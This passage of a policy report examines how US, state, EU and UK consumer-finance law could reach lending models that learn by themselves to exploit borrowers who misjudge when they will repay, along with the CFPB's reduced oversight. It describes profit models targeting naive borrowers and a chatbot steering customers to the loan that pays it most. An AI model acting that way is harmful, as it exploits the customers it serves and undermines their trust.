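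That arithmetic favors the regulator, but the lender could respond in two ways. First, some of the 60 may have known they would be late and wanted low payments at the start, in which case their $140 isn't an injury. Second, the lender could claim wider benefits, such as cheaper credit for everyone because its software is efficient. Gillis and colleagues warn that counting benefits this broadly would excuse many harmful practices. They would count only benefits that depend on the disputed practice.

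### Why "abusive" fits best

According to the CFPB's *Policy Statement on Abusiveness*, issued in 2023, a practice can be abusive in two ways. A firm can materially interfere with a customer's ability to understand a term, or it can take unreasonable advantage of any of these:

- her lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions;
- her inability to protect her own interests when she chooses or uses the product;
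- her reasonable reliance on the firm to act in her interests.

The first item on this list comes close to describing exploitation of a naive customer. A regulator doesn't have to prove separately that the injury was substantial, that the customer couldn't avoid it, or that it outweighed the benefits. Accurate disclosure isn't a complete defense, because a borrower can read about a late charge without understanding how much it is likely to cost her. The last item could apply to a chatbot or comparison site that promises to find the right loan and then picks the one that pays it most.

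Still, the lender could argue that she understood the loan and misjudged only when she would repay it. The regulator would answer that the loan's cost depends on when the borrower repays, so a borrower who badly misjudges that doesn't understand the cost. The statute doesn't settle this disagreement or define when an advantage becomes "unreasonable", which matters because most firms know more about their products than their customers do.

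Intent is even harder to settle when a model has learned the practice by itself. The statute doesn't mention intent, and the CFPB said in a 2023 policy statement that it didn't have to prove intent to show that a firm had interfered with customers' understanding. It withdrew that policy statement in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the statute is unchanged. A lender could argue that it can't "take advantage" of a misunderstanding it doesn't know about. A court might accept this if the lender's staff had looked only at total profit, but would be less likely to if its auditor had already reported the problem.

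The maximum penalty depends on what the lender knew. Dodd-Frank caps fines at $5,000 a day for an ordinary violation, $25,000 for a reckless one and $1 million for a knowing one, before adjustments for inflation. A lender that surveys its customers and finds that they underestimate their costs therefore risks a larger fine than a lender that runs no survey. This gives lenders a reason to avoid the audits described earlier unless a regulator requires them.

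### Putting numbers on "unfair"

For *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis and colleagues trained models on three public datasets to predict income in the 1994 US census, credit risk among German borrowers, and mortgage approvals in the Boston area. For each dataset, they kept between 250 and 464 models with similar accuracy. They measured each model's accuracy and the gap between groups in how often it gave a favorable prediction, comparing men with women in the German data and white with non-white people in the other two.

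They then treated one model in each set as the lender's current choice and looked for replacements that the law might prefer. They compared unfairness with disparate impact, the doctrine in discrimination law under which a neutral rule can be illegal if it harms a protected group and a less harmful rule would serve the business well enough. They translated the two as follows:

| | Disparate impact | Unfairness |
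|---|---|---|
| What triggers a case | A gap of meaningful size, for example 10 points | Substantial injury, which might need a larger gap, for example 15 points |
| Which replacement models qualify | Those that lose no more than a set amount of accuracy, up to 2 percent | Those that narrow the gap by 1 to 4 points for each point of accuracy lost |

Suppose a replacement is 3 points less accurate and narrows the gap by 8 points. It loses too much accuracy to qualify under disparate impact. Under unfairness, it qualifies if a replacement must narrow the gap by at least 2 points for each point of accuracy lost, but not if it must narrow the gap by at least 4.

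The two doctrines often gave different results in the simulations. In the German data, one replacement passed every version of the unfairness test but no version of the disparate impact test. Some models in that data nearly eliminated the gap between men and women while losing 4.5 percent in accuracy. In the mortgage data, a different replacement qualified under disparate impact but under none of the unfairness trade-offs. Gillis and colleagues chose their thresholds to show which decisions regulators have yet to make, and don't claim that the thresholds are correct.

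Gillis and colleagues left avoidability out of the simulation, partly because it depends on how a lender uses its model. They also note the argument that discrimination is unavoidable by definition, since a person can't change her race to get a better loan. But a borrower can change when she repays, so avoidability could decide the whole case when the harm comes from a forecasting error.

The trade-off also changes. In the two-loan example, a model that stops exploiting the borrower saves her $140 and costs the lender $140. An auditor could replace accuracy with the lender's profit in the formula, but if a dollar saved by the borrower counted the same as a dollar lost by the lender, the result would be even. A stricter test, which required the borrower to save more than the lender lost, would always favor the lender. The statute counts benefits to "consumers or to competition", so the lender's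 profit should matter only as far as it lowers prices or keeps rivals in the market. Regulators would have to say how to measure those effects.

The CFPB once tried to treat discrimination as an unfair practice in its examination manual. A federal court struck that down in 2023, and the CFPB dropped its appeal in 2025. It has also stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025*.

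### Fewer federal examiners

Regulators can punish exploitation under UDAAP, but they first have to find it. For that they depend mostly on examinations, in which CFPB staff inspect a company's records and question its employees. Examinations are among the few occasions when an outsider could see a lender's objective without a lawsuit.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the CFPB's recent work in December 2026. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the agency adopted new priorities in 2025 and 2026 that reduced its oversight:

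| | What changed |
|---|---|
| Examinations under way | CFPB closed 83 percent |
| Enforcement cases | CFPB dismissed or withdrew 57 percent |
| New enforcement cases | One since the new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year before |
| Staff | Down by 679, or almost 40 percent, from January 2025 to July 2026 |
| Further staff cuts | CFPB proposed to cut 67 percent of its workforce, and litigation over the plan continues |

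The CFPB told GAO that the closed examinations and cases did not fit its new priorities, which it said would reduce the burden on companies and respect the limits of its authority. It did not answer questions about trends in its supervision.

CFPB examinations resumed in the spring of 2026 in a milder form. *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* (Gillison, 2026) reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the agency selected about 70 companies for the year, half the usual number. More than half of the spring examinations ended in an "expedited review", meaning examiners found minor lapses at most. Such reviews used to be rare, because the CFPB picks the companies it considers riskiest. Austin Hinkle, a former senior lawyer in the CFPB's supervision division, said so many expedited reviews suggested that the agency's leaders had picked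 the wrong companies or that staff were under orders to back off.

The CFPB also said it would concentrate on banks instead of companies such as payday lenders, which no other federal agency examines. Banks have other supervisors, such as the FDIC, whose examination procedures include UDAAP (FDIC, 2024). The FTC can sue payday lenders and cash-advance apps, as it did with Cleo, but it relies on an older law that bans unfair and deceptive practices, not abusive ones. The FTC is the more active agency, but its law would therefore be the hardest to use against a cash-advance app that disclosed everything accurately.

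Complaints are a weaker way to find learned exploitation, because customers rarely know that a model chose their offer. A researcher could still notice a pattern if customers kept writing that they had expected to pay $20 but paid $290. However, the CFPB has decided to stop publishing what customers write, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

### What the states have taken up

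Every US state has a law against deceptive practices, and most of these laws also cover unfair ones. Attorneys general can typically seek court orders, penalties and refunds, and customers can usually sue too. But Gillis and colleagues report that seven states exempt most lenders and that few state laws mention abusive practices. New York's law covered only deception until February 2026, when a new statute let the attorney general also act against unfair and abusive practices.

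Dodd-Frank also lets state attorneys general enforce the federal ban, including the part about abusive practices, against payday lenders, apps and state-chartered banks. When the company is a national bank, they can enforce only the CFPB's rules, and the CFPB has never written a general rule on what counts as abusive. The states are therefore best placed to act against the companies that the CFPB now examines least.

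States have picked up several cases that the CFPB dropped. New York's attorney general sued the company behind Zelle over fraud on its payment network, and sued Capital One in May 2025 over its savings accounts. The Capital One suit is more relevant here because it alleged that the bank profited from customers who didn't notice a better offer. According to the complaint, Capital One kept existing savers in an account paying 0.3 percent while promoting a nearly identical one that paid more than 4 percent. As with the UK insurers, the alleged plan was made by people, not an AI system. Colorado's case against EarnIn concerns the price of its cash advances.

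None of these cases required the state to work out what a model had learned. That would take expert staff and access to the lender's records, and states differ in how closely they supervise lenders. The CFPB used to share some of this work, but GAO found that it had stopped taking part in multistate examinations and had withdrawn from joint enforcement. The CFPB also plans to pay less attention to companies in states with "ample authority", but it hasn't said which companies those are.

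### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who first proposed an agency like the CFPB, will probably chair the Senate Banking Committee. Chittum (2026), in *Wall Street banks brace for ‘political theater’ as Democrats return to power*, reports that banks expect hearings and subpoenas but little new law, because President Trump can veto bills and his appointees still run the bank regulators. A Citi analyst quoted in the article said Congress can't change banks' business models much unless a regulator acts.

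Subpoenas could still be useful when an AI system has learned to exploit customers' mistakes. A committee could demand the lender's objective for the system, its A/B test results and its revenue from each type of fee, which are most of the records an auditor would want. The committee could publish its findings but could not fine the lender or order refunds.

The Senate also votes on the next CFPB director. CBS News expects a struggle over nominees in general (*What Trump's final 2 years in office will look like with Democrats in charge*), so the CFPB could remain under temporary leadership. The election has also made permanent limits on the agency less likely. In July, House Republicans asked its acting director, Russell Vought, how to write such limits into law (Berry, 2026, *Republicans ask CFPB's Vought how to curb agency's power*).

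### European rules and two American ones about algorithms

Several other rules deal more directly with algorithms or customers' biases. They differ in whether they would help anyone find exploitation and whether they would punish it:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it find exploitation? | Would it punish exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Applies since February 2025 | No | Yes, for some vulnerable groups and serious harm |
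| EU AI Act: duties for credit scoring | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | Partly, through the records it requires | No, only breaches of the duties |
| EU consumer credit directive | Applies since November 20, 2026 | No | Rarely, but price limits can make it unprofitable |
| EU distance-selling rules for financial services | Apply since June 19, 2026 | No | Only if it relies on a manipulative screen |
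| UK Consumer Duty | Applies since July 2023 | Yes, if firms monitor their customers properly | Yes |
| New York notice for algorithmic prices | Applies since November 2025 | No | No |
| US securities proposal on predictive analytics | Withdrawn in June 2025 | It would have, at investment firms | It would have, at investment firms |

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts the person's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's purpose or only its effect, so a firm can't avoid the ban by showing that the model learned the practice without instructions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission's guidance gives the example of an algorithm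 that targets ads for predatory financial products at people who live in poor areas and are in desperate financial trouble.

But naivety isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. This ban doesn't protect a borrower with a good salary who always thinks she will repay next month, although the profit model might score her highest because she rarely defaults. Courts would also have to decide whether a loss the size of the one in the two-loan example is "significant".

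The Act's credit-scoring duties cover systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy. Firms will have to manage these systems' risks, keep logs and documentation, and put people in charge of overseeing them. The duties clearly cover a model that predicts default, but they may not cover a separate profit model that decides which loan each approved borrower sees, because that model doesn't assess creditworthiness. The required records could help an auditor, but they may leave out the profit model.

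The new consumer credit directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including very small ones and many "buy now, pay later" plans that the old directive left out. Lenders must tell a customer when automated processing of her data has shaped her offer. If software helped assess her creditworthiness, she can ask for an explanation and a review by a person. Member states must also have measures against excessive charges, such as caps on interest rates or on the total cost of credit. The caps are probably the most effective part, since a lender under a low enough cap gains nothing by using a model to find people who will repay late.

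The distance-selling rules cover financial contracts that people make online or by phone, unless a more specific EU law applies. They forbid screens that manipulate customers or impair their choices, and they let customers dealing with a chatbot ask for a human. They would apply to a misleading button, but would be harder to apply to a clear, honest screen that only the most naive customers receive.

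The UK Consumer Duty comes closest to covering learned exploitation. It requires financial firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Under the FCA's rules, a firm fails to act in good faith if, for example, it exploits customers' behavioral biases to create demand for a product. Firms also have to check whether any group of customers gets worse results than others, and act if one does.

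Under the Duty, foreseeability depends on what a firm knew or should have known, so ignorance is a much weaker defense than it may be in the US. If a lender's profit model predicts a 60 percent chance that a borrower will pay $290, the lender can hardly claim that this was unforeseeable. It can still argue that the borrower understood and accepted the risk, since the FCA doesn't hold firms responsible for risks they reasonably believe a customer has accepted. Payment records can't settle whether the borrower did, so a firm that monitors only what customers pay could miss the exploitation or explain it away. Customers can't sue over a breach of the Duty, but they can complain to an ombudsman.

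New York's notice law is much narrower. A business that uses personal data to set a customer's price must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The law exempts financial institutions covered by federal financial-privacy law, including most lenders. A business that omits the notice faces a penalty of up to $1,000, regardless of how the algorithm set the price.

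The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms, proposed a more ambitious rule in 2023. Brokers and advisers would have had to test whether software that predicts or guides investors' behavior put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. If it did, they would have had to remove the conflict or neutralize its effect, even if no one could prove intent or show that an investor had misunderstood. A similar rule for lenders would apply directly to a model's objective. It would be a bigger change for lenders than for investment advisers, because lenders generally don't already owe their clients a duty of loyalty, as advisers do.

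### The industry's objections

Banks argue that words like "abusive" are unclear. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI, 2023), which represents large US banks, objected that the CFPB's 2023 policy statement didn't explain how abusive practices differ from unfair or deceptive ones. It also argued that Congress must have meant "abusive" to describe something worse than either, and that the CFPB was threatening routine practices that the market needs.

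The last complaint has some merit. Zero-percent introductory offers are common, and while some of the people who take them forecast badly, others save a lot of money. A regulator that called every such offer abusive would deprive the second group of those savings. An open-ended standard also gives whoever runs the agency a lot of discretion. The CFPB reversed its position on payday loans between 2017 and 2020 even though the statute hadn't changed.

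Investment firms raised a similar objection to the SEC's proposal, saying it defined the technology so broadly that it might cover an ordinary spreadsheet. A firm that can't tell what such a rule allows may give up useful software.

The CFPB has been moving toward the banks' position. It has promised to avoid "novel legal theories" in enforcement, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*, and a case about what a model had learned would almost certainly rest on one. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expected the CFPB to define "unfair," "deceptive" and "abusive," the three terms in UDAAP, by rule. The agency planned early steps toward that rule for November 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026), and was also reconsidering what remains of its payday rule.

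A precise definition would tell lenders which practices are banned, but a model trained to maximize profit would be good at finding profitable practices the definition left out. If a rule counted only hidden fees as abusive, a lender could disclose every fee and still use the model to find people who would misjudge how they will repay. A rule defining abuse could also restrict state attorneys general who enforce the federal ban, and a later CFPB director who disagreed with it would need a new rulemaking to replace it.
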